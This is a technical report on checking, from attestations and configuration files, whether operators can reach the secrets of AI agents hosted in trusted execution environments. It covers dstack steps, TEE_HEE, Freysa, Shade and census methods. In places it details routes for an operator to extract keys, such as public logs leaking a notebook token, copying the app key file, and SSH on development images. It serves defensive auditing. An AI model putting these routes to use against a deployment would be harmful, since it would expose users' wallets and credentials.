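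Phala's sample configuration has two further weaknesses:

- It puts a hash of the viewer's password in the compose file. Anyone who has the file can test guesses against the hash on their own computer, and would quickly find the sample password, which is "secret".
- It gives Dozzle access to Docker's socket and names the image `amir20/dozzle:latest`. Whoever controls that label could replace the viewer with a program that uses the socket to take over the machine.

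The agent can also send its logs to a server outside the enclave. The checklist suggests Grafana Loki, a program that collects logs from many machines. If the compose file contains the server's address, a verifier can at least see where the logs go. If the address is an encrypted variable, the verifier can't see it, and a malicious host could replace it with the address of its own server.

A program that copies every log line to a database would keep the agent's token long after the deployer had closed the browser window. Phala's *What's New* (2026) records that in April the company added log stream addresses to the information its API returns, which makes it easier for software to follow a log.

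### Platforms that restrict output

Some platforms keep output inside by default, or make the permission to read it part of what a verifier can check.

Google's Confidential Space divides the decision between the program's author and the operator who runs it. The operator can ask for the program's output by setting `tee-container-log-redirect` to `true` or `cloud_logging`, as Google Cloud explains. But the author can overrule the operator with a label on the container image, `tee.launch_policy.log_redirect`. Google Cloud lists three values:

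| Value | Effect |
|---|---|
| `debugonly` (default) | The operator can redirect output only on the debug image |
| `always` | The operator can redirect output on either image |
| `never` | The operator can't redirect output on either image |

An author who forgets about logging therefore gets the safer result in production, whereas Phala's default does the reverse. Changing the label changes the image's hash, so a verifier who has the image can read the policy and match it to the attestation. If the value is `always`, the verifier should assume the operator has turned redirection on. For many agents the author and operator are the same team, so the policy protects followers only if somebody checks the label.

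Confidential Containers, the open-source project that Red Hat's product builds on, supports a similar rule in the policy inside the confidential VM. The host has to send a `ReadStreamRequest` to read a container's output. If the attested policy refuses these requests, the usual Kubernetes command for reading logs doesn't work.

Turnkey captures an application's output only in debug mode, so a customer can't use this feature to read an agent's logs while showing followers a normal attestation. But developers have to reproduce a fault in their test application to see the output.

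These rules cover only the logs that the platform handles. An agent with internet access can send the same text to any server, so a verifier still has to read the agent's code.

### When public logs help outsiders

An agent's published output can show outsiders what the agent did, which an attestation can't. The attestation identifies the program, but a language model may respond differently each time and may receive its instructions after launch. A follower who wants to know why an agent sold its coins, or whether somebody told it to, needs a record of its actions.

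Much depends on what goes into the record:

| Content of the log | Use to an outsider | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the agent's transactions | The outsider can look them up on the blockchain | Very low, since the transactions are already public |
| Prompts and the model's replies | They may show who influenced a decision | They may contain private messages or passwords |
| Complete error objects | They help mainly with debugging | They may contain working tokens |
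| All environment variables | They show how the deployer configured the agent | They expose every secret the deployer supplied |

Filtering out secrets by their appearance is unreliable. An Ethereum private key and a transaction hash are both 32 bytes long, and programs usually print both as 64 hexadecimal digits, so a filter that looks for this pattern can't remove the key without also removing the hashes that outsiders need. It is safer for the agent to publish only particular fields, such as the time, the type of action and the transaction hash. zkSecurity similarly suggested that dstack consider removing the automatic logs, so that developers would have to choose what to release through a separate interface.

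Raw container logs are also poor evidence, because the quote doesn't cover them. The host passes them on and could delete or change a line. If the agent signs each entry with a key whose public half is in its quote, readers can detect changes, and if it also numbers the entries, they can detect deletions. Under Phala's November 2026 rules, ordinary followers can't open the container logs unless a workspace member sends them a link, so an agent has to publish any public record some other way.

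A deployer who turns `public_logs` off can still let outsiders check the agent's measurements by leaving `public_tcbinfo` on.

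## How an outsider can check a deployment from its attestation

To check whether an operator can reach an agent's secrets, a verifier has to identify the software running in the enclave and then determine who can get access through it. Tools automate most of the first step, but the second requires reading the configuration and code.

The six steps below are for dstack on Intel TDX. The worked example is the app-compose file for the Jupyter notebook in zkSecurity's audit. Anyone who could open that notebook could also read the secrets of an agent on the same machine.

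### Step 1: Get a fresh quote and the event log

The verifier needs the quote, the event log, the app-compose file and a description of the virtual machine. An application can publish these itself if its developer adds a web endpoint for them, which Phala's `dstack-verifier` expects to be called `/attestation`. According to the *Security Model* of OAuth3 Enclave, a service that stores people's credentials so that agents can use them, anyone can fetch the service's compose hash from a public address without an account.

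Phala's own interface wouldn't return evidence for the sample, because it does so only for deployers who opted in, and the sample sets `public_tcbinfo` to false. The deployer could still send a quote privately. If they refuse, the check ends here, because the verifier has no evidence for any claim about the enclave.

The quote also has to be recent, which the verifier can ensure by requiring a random number, or nonce, in the report data. Phala's *Verification Guide* recommends using a new nonce every time and running the checks outside the enclave, since a compromised machine could fake the results of its own checks.

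Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Processing and reported in finding 7 that the server's attestation contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could copy its attestation and the keys for its encrypted connections, then run a fake server anywhere and show the old attestation to every new user. Each user's phone would accept it and send messages to the attacker. Meta fixed this by putting a random value from each new connection into the attestation.

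Rahul Saxena raised a similar point about dstack's attested connections in January 2026. Phala called the matter a design tradeoff and decided not to change the connections. It argued that the attack requires extracting a key from a production machine, and that the right response would then be to revoke that machine's measurements. That argument is reasonable if extracting a key takes a rare break-in, but on the sample machine, anyone with access to the notebook can copy the keys, and nobody else would know there was anything to revoke.

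The report data should cover both the nonce and the connection's public key, for example as SHA256(nonce ‖ public key). If it covered only the nonce, a fake server could forward the nonce to the real machine and pass back the genuine quote, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that it was connected to the enclave.

### Step 2: Check the signature and the flags

The verifier can check Intel's signature with `dcap-qvl` on their own computer. Phala also offers an online service for this, but people who use it have to trust Phala's answer.

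Next come the flags. Dstack TEE, the GitHub organisation that hosts dstack's code, published an example of the whole check, with a quote from a real machine and a script called `verify.py`. The quote's `td_attributes` field contains these eight bytes:

`00 00 00 10 00 00 00 00`

The first byte is zero, so debug mode was off. The 10 in the fourth byte is an unrelated setting.

The verifier should also reject hardware with missing security patches. Until early 2026, dstack's verifier reported an outdated or revoked patch level but left the user to act on it. It now enforces this check by default. Phala has also deprecated `is_valid`, a single yes-or-no result, because it wants developers to check the security status themselves. Phala's platform guide still describes `is_valid: true` as the sign that all checks have passed, and `verify.py` still prints the patch status without rejecting anything.

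### Step 3: Match the operating system to an approved production image

The tool `dstack-mr` calculates the values that MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 should have for a given image and virtual hardware configuration. *Computing measurements*, a guide to this calculation, says that no single set of values fits a dstack version, because the values vary with factors such as the number of GPUs and the QEMU version. Two agents on the same production image can therefore have different measurements.

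If all four values match, the verifier knows which image is running but still has to decide whether that image is acceptable. People could easily miss this step. Dstack TEE's script calculates the expected values from `dstack-dev-0.4.0`, a development image, so a developer who copied the script without changing that line would get a successful result for a machine with remote login.

The verifier should also check that the key service's list of permitted images contains only production images.

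### Step 4: Replay the log

The compose hash is in the event log, which the hardware hasn't signed. The verifier therefore has to repeat the register's hash calculation and compare the result with the signed value of RTMR3. The calculation uses a digest of each event:

digest = SHA384(type ‖ ":" ‖ name ‖ ":" ‖ payload)

The event that records the app-compose file is named `compose-hash`, and its payload is the file's hash. Its type is a fixed number that marks dstack's events.

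The verifier also has to calculate each digest from its payload, because the digest listed beside it in the log may not match. A host could replace a payload with the hash of a harmless file and leave the old digest in place. A verifier who relies on the listed digests would then get the right value for RTMR3 and believe the false hash. `verify.py` recalculates the digests and would catch this. Phala's *Verify Your Application* describes a replay that relies on the listed digests. In February 2026, Phala clarified its documentation because people could misread the verifier's `event_log_verified` result as a check of what the events meant.

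Phala's guide also has a shorter "basic" procedure, which compares the compose hash but skips the replay. The guide calls this procedure suitable for most uses, but Phala's security checklist warns that without a replay, an attacker could alter the events and claim a different compose hash. The basic procedure is therefore too weak for checking an agent whose operator might be dishonest.

A verifier can't skip the replay by comparing RTMR3 with a published value. According to Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026), dstack now records ten events there, and one depends on which copy of the key service the machine reaches. RTMR3 can therefore change at every start, even if the configuration stays the same.

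The same tutorial offers a shortcut. MR-CONFIG-ID is a 48-byte field in the quote that QEMU sets before the machine starts. For an application that uses a key service, it contains:

0x02 ‖ Keccak256(compose hash ‖ application ID ‖ key provider type ‖ key provider ID) ‖ 15 zero bytes

The verifier can compute this value in advance and compare it directly, without an event log. But QEMU runs on the host, so the host sets the value. It is informative only because dstack's operating system won't finish starting unless the app-compose file matches it. A host that boots a modified version of that operating system could enter the expected value and run something else.

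Step 3 is therefore still necessary, although Phala's "complete" sample program checks only the signature and this field. The program also calls Python's SHA3-256 function where the format requires Keccak-256. The two give different results, so the program may reject a correctly configured machine.

### Step 5: Hash the app-compose file

The verifier calculates the SHA-256 hash of the app-compose file and compares it with the payload of the `compose-hash` event. This requires the whole app-compose file, which contains other settings as well as the developer's Docker configuration.

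### Step 6: Read the file, then the code

At this point the verifier has the right file and can find out what it permits. The sample opens the notebook on port 8888 and gives it the virtual machine's whole filesystem and the dstack socket. Four other lines also matter:

| Line | What it means for the agent's secrets |
|---|---|
| `image: quay.io/jupyter/base-notebook` | The file doesn't name the image by its hash, so the software can change |
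| `GRANT_SUDO=yes` | Someone using the notebook can run commands as the container's root user |
| `public_logs: true` | The operator can read what the notebook prints |
| `allowed_envs: ["API_KEY"]` | The deployer knows this key, and a malicious host can replace it |

Some lines are more dangerous in combination. The file sets no password for the notebook. Jupyter normally creates a random login token when it starts and prints it to the log. Since the logs are public, anyone can probably get the token and open the notebook.

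From there, an operator could copy the application's keys from `/host/dstack/.appkeys.json`:

- **The disk key** unlocks the encrypted disk. The operator doesn't need it while the machine is running, because the disk is already open. But with a copy of the key, a host could decrypt the disk later from outside.
- **The key for environment variables** decrypts the deployer's settings, including any old encrypted files that the host has kept.
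- **The signing key** lets the operator sign messages as the application.

The current value of `API_KEY` is in another file, `/host/dstack/.host-shared/.decrypted-env`. If an agent ran in a second container, the operator could also read whatever it had saved, such as a wallet key.

Keeping the wallet key only in memory wouldn't protect it, because the shared filesystem probably includes Docker's socket, which the operator could use to start a container that reads the agent's memory. The operator could also pass the freshness check by using the dstack socket to generate their own quote containing the verifier's nonce.

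If the machine runs on a production image, it passes steps 2 to 5, and only someone who reads the file will find the problem. Dstack TEE's example unintentionally illustrates this. Its app-compose file describes a nearly identical notebook with full privileges added, and the script checks the file's hash but not what the file allows.

Phala's 21-item checklist has the same gap. It ends with a proof that if every item passes, "no compromise is possible". The proof assumes that an attacker has to modify something, such as the operating system, the application or the keys, and shows that each modification would make a check fail. But someone who opens the sample notebook modifies nothing. The sample fails one item because it doesn't name its image by hash. If the deployer corrected that, the file could pass the whole list, since none of the items covers open ports, shared folders, root access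 or logs. The checklist can establish which software is running, but to rule out operator access, a verifier also has to show that this software gives nobody a way in.

The verifier needs the source code to see where the agent creates, stores, prints or sends its secrets. They trace the hash of each container image to a version of the code, either by rebuilding the image or by using Sigstore, a service that can link an image to the GitHub commit and automated build that produced it.

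### Configuration files that the quote doesn't cover

A verifier can complete all six steps without seeing `.sys-config.json` or `.user-config`, the two files that zkSecurity found unmeasured. The dstack developers' view that these files needn't be measured is easier to defend for `.sys-config.json`, which mainly contains the addresses of other services. If the host points the machine at a different key service, the identity recorded in RTMR3 changes. If the host chooses a different container registry, that registry can't supply false software for an image named by its hash, but it might for an image named only by a label, so this part of the defence depends on the deployer having named the images by hash.

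The risk from `.user-config`, a file dstack makes available to the application, depends on how the agent uses it. If an agent reads its instructions or its model's address from the file, the host can change them without affecting the quote. The verifier should search the code for any use of the file. A developer who needs the file can have the agent record its hash in RTMR3 before reading it.

Phala's cloud service also stores a machine's SSH keys in its user configuration. On a development image, a verifier can therefore tell that remote login exists but not who holds the keys.

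### Keys exposed under an earlier version

A quote describes the machine as it is now, but the machine may hold secrets that are much older. Phala's *Getting Started* notes that dstack's application ID stays the same after an update. The keys that depend on that ID also stay the same.

Suppose a deployer launches the sample notebook in March and copies `.appkeys.json`. In April they replace the notebook with a carefully written agent that has no login and no public logs. A verifier who goes through every step in May will find nothing wrong, but the deployer still has the keys.

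The copied disk key may even expose secrets that didn't exist in March. OAuth3 Enclave's documentation gives the formula for it, in which HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys:

disk key = HKDF(key service's root key, application ID ‖ instance ID ‖ "app-disk-crypt-key")

Updating the same machine changes none of these inputs. If the April agent generates a wallet key and saves it to disk, a deployer who owns the server can copy the encrypted disk and decrypt it with the disk key from March. A new machine would have a different instance ID and therefore a different disk key.

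A deployer could also expose an enclave's secrets on purpose after launch. *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a post on the Flashbots forum, describes a deployer who updates an application so that it copies out its private data, then updates it again to remove the evidence. If the update involves only the enclave and the key service, nobody watching the blockchain will see it. The post warns that requiring several people to approve updates doesn't remove this risk.

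A public record of versions helps more. If a dstack application uses a blockchain contract to approve its compose hashes, a verifier can look up every hash the contract has ever allowed and ask the deployer for the matching files. If the deployer can't produce one, the verifier has to assume that version might have leaked the keys. The verifier also needs to know which operating system images the key service accepted over the same period. Many applications may lack such a record. OAuth3 Enclave lists this among its known limitations, and also says that its operator supplies the secret that signs users' login tokens.

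The event log offers a quick partial test. By default, an application's ID is the first 20 bytes of its first compose hash. Dstack TEE's sample log contains these two values:

```
app-id:       06768e6df639ce3be65e9e5321f8b2d82dbffb01
compose-hash: 06768e6df639ce3be65e9e5321f8b2d82dbffb01c74323462d34c2feb9653aff
```

The ID matches the start of the hash, so this machine was running the application's original file. If they differed, the deployer would have either updated the file or chosen the ID some other way. Even with a match, the deployer could have earlier switched to another version and back.

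Phala suggests repeating the checks on a schedule. This makes a brief change riskier for the operator, who could still make one between checks. Creating a separate application for the finished agent is safer. An agent can also generate its wallet key after it starts and keep it only in memory, so earlier versions can't access it. However, a restart then erases the key, and the wallet is lost.

### Andrew Miller's runbook for coding agents

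Reading the source code takes more skill than any other step, and few of an agent's followers will do it. Andrew Miller, whom dstack lists among its original contributors, has written instructions for having an AI coding agent read the code instead. The instructions are part of dstack-webhost, an early-stage platform for running small web applications inside a dstack machine.

The platform is designed to keep each audit short. All applications share the same underlying software, so an auditor can study it once and then read only the few pages of code specific to each project. A project starts in a development mode without attestation. When its developer promotes it to attested mode, the platform records a hash of the source code and begins a log of management actions.

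dstack-webhost's *Auditing a project* starts from a set of evidence that ties the running code to a GitHub commit. The coding agent then has to find out whether that code does what its developer claims, even if an attacker controls the inputs and the host:

1. It runs a copy of the application on an ordinary computer, where it can read the logs and change the stored files, which it couldn't do in production.
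2. It finds the developer's claim about what users can trust. If there isn't one, that is the first finding.
3. It lists the conditions that must hold for the claim to be true, and reads the code that could affect each of them.
4. It tries to break those conditions. It might send malformed requests, supply a false time, edit saved data, restart the program halfway through a task or send many requests at once.
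5. It writes and signs a report that covers what it tested, what it found, what it left out and how confident it is.

Miller's example program keeps a decryption key secret until a chosen time. The agent requests the key before, at and after that time, and replaces one of the program's clocks with one that runs ahead.

The same method would suit an agent with a wallet. One condition might be that the wallet key and login tokens never appear in the logs. A coding agent could make an outside service return errors, then search the output of the wallet agent's local copy for secrets. This could reveal a leak inside a library that someone reading only the wallet agent's own code would miss.

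The runbook deliberately leaves out the platform and the enclave hardware, so it won't detect debug mode or a development image. An auditor has to combine it with the earlier steps. Miller also offers dstack-webhost's *Agent verifier skill*, a lighter procedure in which an AI agent receives only a web address and writes a verdict on whether to trust the application. As of April 2026, according to dstack-webhost's *RFC*, this procedure did not yet include tools for reading the measurements in the quote. The platform also had no blockchain record of who operated each machine, and Miller requires every verdict to mention that. The platform's log starts only at promotion, so it doesn't record what happened to a secret during development.

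### Where each setting shows

| Setting | Where a verifier can see it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Debug mode | First byte of `td_attributes` in the quote | Whether the same keys were ever in a debug machine |
| Development image | RTMR2, compared with a list of production images | Who holds the login keys, and whether anyone has used them |
| Secret supplied from outside | Variable names in `allowed_envs`, and the code that uses them | The value, and who else has a copy |
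| Login through a container | Ports, images and start commands in the app-compose file | Who knows the password, and what they did |
| Shared folders and sockets | The `volumes` lines in the app-compose file | Which files or keys somebody has copied |
| Public logs | `public_logs` in the app-compose file | What the agent has printed, and who has read it |
| Image without a hash | The `image` lines in the app-compose file | Which software the machine downloaded |
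| Settings in `.user-config` | Only the code that reads the file | The contents, unless the agent records their hash |
| Earlier versions | The blockchain contract's history, if the application uses one | Which approved versions ran, and what they leaked |

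## How often launched agents have had these settings

Nobody appears to have published a count of launched agents by operating system image, debug flag or origin of their secrets, so there is no rate to report for these settings. The available evidence consists of totals from one hosting company, daily checks of services that run language models, attestations published by the developers of a few agents, and studies of enclave software in general.

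### Totals that leave out the settings

Phala probably has the most data. Its product page *Private AI-agents* lists 12,783 confidential VMs deployed for agents and 2,591 distinct compose hashes, as of about June 2026. It doesn't break down either total by image type, log setting or permitted variables.

The two totals count VMs and compose hashes, not agents. Launching the same agent ten times while testing adds ten VMs, and editing a line of its app-compose file adds a compose hash. Two different agents can also share a hash if they download their code from an address in an encrypted variable.

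Few of the machines still seem to be running. Phala's live counts for five agent frameworks add up to 213, of which 193 belong to Clawdi, which runs the personal assistant OpenClaw. People give such an assistant access to their own inboxes and calendars, so it is no surprise if they know the passwords it uses.

Phala also has a public attestation explorer, the *Trust Center*, where anyone can browse verified dstack applications. Its sample certificate has marks for the hardware, source code, operating system, network encryption and root of trust, but none for remote login, readable logs or secrets supplied from outside. Someone could use the explorer to find applications, but they would still have to read each app-compose file to check those settings.

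### Development images at a model service

The closest thing to a census is *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry covering services that run language models in enclaves. It requests attestations from several providers every day and checks them automatically. Its maintainers add findings from manual audits.

One of those findings concerns RedPill, which sells access to language models. On 5 May 2026, its models with names beginning `phala/` were running on dstack development images with an SSH server. The app-compose file permitted a variable called `DSTACK_AUTHORIZED_KEYS`, and the pre-launch script copied the operator's key from that variable into root's list of accepted keys. Anyone with the matching private key could log in as root and read users' prompts.

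In the registry's table, the affected type of machine passes the automated checks of the quote, the nonce and the compose hash. The measured script included the login route, but somebody had to read the script to find it. According to the registry, RedPill could close the route by switching to the production image, without editing the app-compose file.

According to the registry, this applied to every `phala/` model. However, its table lists six of them and shows four as coming through NEAR or another provider, Chutes, so the finding may cover only two. Either way, a commercial service was running with remote login enabled. An agent that used one of the affected models would have exposed its prompts to RedPill's operator, even if its developers had configured the agent's own enclave well.

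### What readers could check about TEE_HEE

TEE_HEE is the best-documented launch of an agent in an enclave. Its developers claimed that it had no root login or SSH server, and readers could test part of that claim.

Phala's *We Know the Truth of AI Agent* (30 October 2024) gives a timeline of the previous day. The agent started at 3:16 pm Pacific time, and its developers announced it at 4:11. By 4:45 someone unconnected with them had created a cryptocurrency inspired by the agent, $TEE, which reached a nominal value of $45 million. Until the developers published all the code at 7:19, people could buy the token but couldn't read the agent's code in full.

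Besides the links to the container and virtual machine images, the announcement had left the quote's location as "TODO". Phala's post and the project's README, Nous Research and Teleport's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), filled most of these gaps. By the day after launch, a technically skilled reader was in this position:

| Question | Public evidence | Could the reader answer it? |
|---|---|---|
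| Is the quote genuine? | The quote file | Yes |
| Was debug mode off? | The attributes in the quote file | Yes |
| Did the operating system include SSH? | The dstack 0.1.0 image | Partly |
| Which agent image ran? | The image's hash and a cryptographic proof | Yes |
| Did another container or port give someone access? | A fragment of the compose file | No |

The answer about SSH is partial for two reasons. Readers could open the published operating system image and look for an SSH server, but Phala acknowledged that readers couldn't yet rebuild the image exactly from its source. It is also unclear how the quote covered the kernel. Phala said that RTMR0 to RTMR2 described the kernel and the initrd, but in the quote Phala decoded, RTMR1 and RTMR2 still had their starting value of zero.

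The hash of the root filesystem was in RTMR3, where software records entries during boot. If neither RTMR0 nor MRTD covered the kernel and initrd, a host could have started a modified system that recorded the expected hash and then loaded a different filesystem. Phala suggested relaunching the same image and comparing the registers. This test requires a TDX server, and it would reveal the gap only if the tester also tried a different kernel and saw no change in the registers.

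The compose file was a bigger obstacle. In that version of dstack it contained the application's API keys in plain text, so the developers couldn't publish it. Phala's workaround was a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement about a secret without revealing it. The program behind the proof did two things:

1. It checked that one particular stretch of the compose file was the line naming TEE_HEE's container image and its hash.
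2. It hashed the whole file and checked that the result matched the application ID recorded in RTMR3.

This shows that the measured file named the right image, but not what the other lines did. Those lines could have started a second container with a web terminal, and the same proof would have worked. There is no sign that they did. The developers could have ruled this out with a longer program that checked that everything except the secret values matched a public template, and that the secret values contained no line breaks, which could introduce extra settings.

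### TEE_HEE's seven-day release

TEE_HEE's credentials were due to be released to its debug log on 5 November 2024. The README lists this seven-day recovery period as a security feature, but it also says that the transfer of control to the AI must be technically irreversible. The transfer of the X account can't be irreversible if its credentials are later released. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) more precisely describes TEE_HEE as an agent whose developers couldn't act in its name "during the run".

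Neither Nous Research nor its partners appear to have said whether the release took place. Someone uploaded changes to the project's repository on 7 November, two days after the deadline, but that doesn't show whether the original machine was still running or what its log contained. If the machine ran for the full week and the program worked, it would have released the credentials without a further decision from anyone, but they may never have appeared if somebody stopped the machine earlier.

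Followers should therefore assume that an administrator has had the password since 5 November 2024. The quote from launch is evidence only of who controlled the account at launch, because its signature stays valid and it still contains the account's name even after the password gets out.

### Freysa and agents built with Eliza

Freysa, an agent launched in November 2024, held prize money that members of the public tried to persuade it to send them. The commentator onchainlu wrote in *Freysa*, a February 2025 profile, that the agent ran in AWS Nitro Enclaves and that not even its creators could manipulate its core operations. A minimum number of committee members had to approve each update, and the new enclave then generated fresh keys. Generating fresh keys is an advantage over dstack's default, under which a new version inherits the old version's keys.

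Freysa also depended on API keys that people paid for, so at least some of its secrets came from outside. Whoever paid for these keys could presumably cancel them, which would interrupt the agent, but the keys were for services, not its wallet, so they would not give that person its money.

*TEE Agent*, the README for Freysa's enclave code, says the agent generates its key pair at random when it starts. It tells readers to rebuild the enclave image on an Amazon server and compare the measurements. On Nitro, this comparison would also reveal whether the enclave was in debug mode. But the README only describes the check, and a reader needs an attestation from the running agent to carry it out.

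Eternis, the company founded by Freysa's creator, offers live attestations for a related service, a proxy server on Freysa's web domain. *Cryptographic Attestation* explains how to check the proxy. The reader sends a nonce and gets back a signed document with the build's identity, a fingerprint of the encryption key and one environment variable, `LOG_LEVEL`, set to `info` in the example. Few attestations include a logging setting. An outsider could use this setting to classify the proxy, but it isn't evidence about the agent that held the prize money.

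Eliza, an open-source framework for agents with fictional personalities, is first on Phala's list, with 1,585 VMs deployed, of which seven were live. Some Eliza agents publish more than a quote. For example, Artela built a public viewer for @AiVinci that shows the agent's signed logs and the enclave report containing the key for checking the signatures. This helps readers confirm that the agent wrote a log entry, but they would need the operating system's measurements and the full configuration to find out whether its deployer could also log in.

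### Shade's local mode

Shade, NEAR's agent framework, can accept an agent that isn't in an enclave at all. A Shade agent acts through a blockchain contract, which decides whether the agent may call protected functions such as requesting a signature for a transaction. NEAR's *Agent Contract* describes a setting called `requires_tee`, which the developer chooses when initialising the contract:

| | `requires_tee = true` | `requires_tee = false` (local mode) |
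|---|---|---|
| Who can register | By default, anyone with a valid attestation | Accounts on the owner's whitelist |
| Code measurements | Must match a list the owner approved | Mock values |
| Physical processor | Must be on an approved list | Mock value |
| Evidence of an enclave | A quote containing the agent's account ID | None |

Local mode lets developers test on a laptop before they pay for an enclave. If a developer launches the agent without turning local mode off, the agent can still call the same protected functions, but the operator can read its memory and files as on any computer. A user who sees only that the contract accepted the agent might assume that someone had checked its enclave.

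Unlike the dstack settings, local mode produces no valid quote that a user could misread. A user can check for local mode by asking for a quote or by looking up the contract's initialisation on the blockchain. That public record would also make it fairly easy to count the contracts still in local mode, though nobody seems to have done so.

Even in enclave mode, whether the operator can reach the secrets depends on which measurements the owner approves. NEAR suggests keeping old measurements valid for a transition period, such as a week, while operators update their agents. An old version that had a login or leaked its key would remain approved during that period. NEAR has since deprecated the framework, which has not been maintained since 19 April 2026, and tells developers not to use it for new projects.

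### Insecure code in 241 enclave projects

For a number based on many projects, the nearest source is a study of source code. In *What You Trust Is Insecure*, Niu and colleagues examined 241 open-source projects that use SGX or TrustZone, an enclave technology found mainly in phones and other devices with Arm processors. They found at least one insecure practice in 61 projects, or 25.3%:

| Practice | Projects | Share of 241 |
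|---|---|---|
| Fixed keys or initialisation vectors in the code | 25 | 10.4% |
| Secrets leaked through logs | 19 | 7.9% |
| Missing input checks | 11 | 4.6% |
| Inadequate identity or attestation checks | 6 | 2.5% |

An initialisation vector is a starting value for a cipher, and some ciphers become insecure if a program reuses it with the same key. The four counts add up to 61, which suggests that the researchers put each project in only one category. If so, projects with several weaknesses would make some of the counts too low.

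The log figure is the most relevant to agents, but it includes programs that printed salts or digests, which may be harmless, as well as programs that printed decrypted data. An agent usually relies on more web services and libraries than a small SGX program, though, so it has more ways to leak a token.

The share of launched agents with one of the settings at issue here could be higher or lower than a quarter, and the study doesn't show which. It covers published code, some of which may never have run outside a laboratory, and most of the agents discussed here run in confidential VMs, not on SGX or TrustZone. More importantly, its categories don't include debug mode, development images, remote login or passwords that a deployer typed in, so a project with perfect code could still be launched with all four.

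### Faults in the software that runs containers

In *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that run ordinary containers inside enclaves: Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos, which use SGX, and Confidential Containers, which uses confidential VMs. They did not test dstack.

Liu and colleagues built a tool with one part inside the enclave and another on the host. The first made requests to the host's operating system, and the second recorded them and sent back altered replies, as a malicious host might. They found twelve new bugs and three further flaws serious enough to receive entries in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities.

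In one of those flaws, Gramine sometimes wrote an incomplete copy of an encrypted file to disk before finishing it. An attacker controlling the host could save that copy and put it back later. If the file was a Redis database's configuration and the copy stopped before the line requiring a password, the attacker could log in without one.

A host can use the standard Kubernetes commands to run programs in a container or read its logs, so a launched agent's exposure on Confidential Containers depends on the policy its deployer chose.

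These results come from laboratory tests of particular versions of four programs. An agent on an affected version might have the same weakness even if its deployer chose every setting carefully, but the study does not show how many agents use those versions.

### How to run a census

A useful census would count agents rather than machines or compose hashes. It could define an agent as one public account, wallet or registry entry that acts for people outside the development team. It would include an agent only if its developers claim that an enclave protects it from its operator, and would leave out personal assistants whose owners are meant to know the passwords.

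Most entries in ERC-8004's identity registry, an obvious place to look for agents, wouldn't qualify for the census. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites research by Xiong and colleagues, who found that many registrations were placeholders, and by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who found richer evidence of activity in only a small subset. The census could require some sign of use, such as a transaction on a main network in the past 30 days. This would also exclude copies of Phala's tutorial agent that never left the test network.

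Researchers can't get the attestations from the identity registry. They could get them from the standard's validation registry, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that no main network in its study had one. They would have to request evidence from each agent, and to find agents that never registered, they would have to search Phala's explorer, Shade contracts and developers' announcements.

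They would then need rules for classifying each agent, fixed before they started:

| Setting | Present if | Absent if |
|---|---|---|
| Debug mode | Any quote has the debug flag on | Every quote collected has it off |
| Development image | The measurements match a development image | They match a production image |
| Injected secret | Someone outside supplied the wallet key or account password, and the agent kept it | The measured code generates or replaces it |
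| Remote login | The configuration or code gives somebody a shell | Two reviewers read both and find no route |
| Readable logs | The operator can read the output | The platform blocks it and the code sends no logs elsewhere |

Anything else would count as unknown. Software alone can check the first two rows, but people have to read code to check the others, so two reviewers should work separately and report how often they disagreed. They should also record whether a readable log contained a secret, since a public log of transaction hashes does no harm.

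Checking each agent once wouldn't be enough, because an earlier version may have exposed the agent's keys. Researchers should collect quotes repeatedly and examine earlier versions wherever a blockchain contract lists them. They should report current and past settings separately.

Agents that publish no evidence are the hardest part. Suppose researchers find 200 qualifying agents, but only 60 publish enough to identify their operating system image, and 15 of those use a development image. The rate among agents with evidence is 15 out of 60, or 25%. The rate among all 200 could be anywhere between these limits:

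lowest = 15 / 200 = 7.5%

highest = (15 + 140) / 200 = 77.5%

The census should publish both limits as well as the 25%. Agents with missing data may not resemble the others, because a deployer with something to hide has a reason not to publish. But missing data doesn't prove that a setting is bad. In one snapshot of the model service registry, 11 of the 22 entries produced no verified quote. Some had timed out or no longer existed, and six belonged to Tinfoil, which the same registry rated well after a manual audit.

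If researchers examined 60 randomly chosen agents and found none in debug mode, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, about one in 22 samples of that size would include no agents in debug mode.

Phala could answer part of the question much sooner. It stores its customers' app-compose files and knows which image each machine uses, so it could publish the number of agent VMs on development images, and the number with public logs, without naming a customer. Outsiders would have to trust the totals, which wouldn't cover agents on other companies' machines. The totals also wouldn't show who else knew the secrets, because that depends on what each agent did with them after it started.
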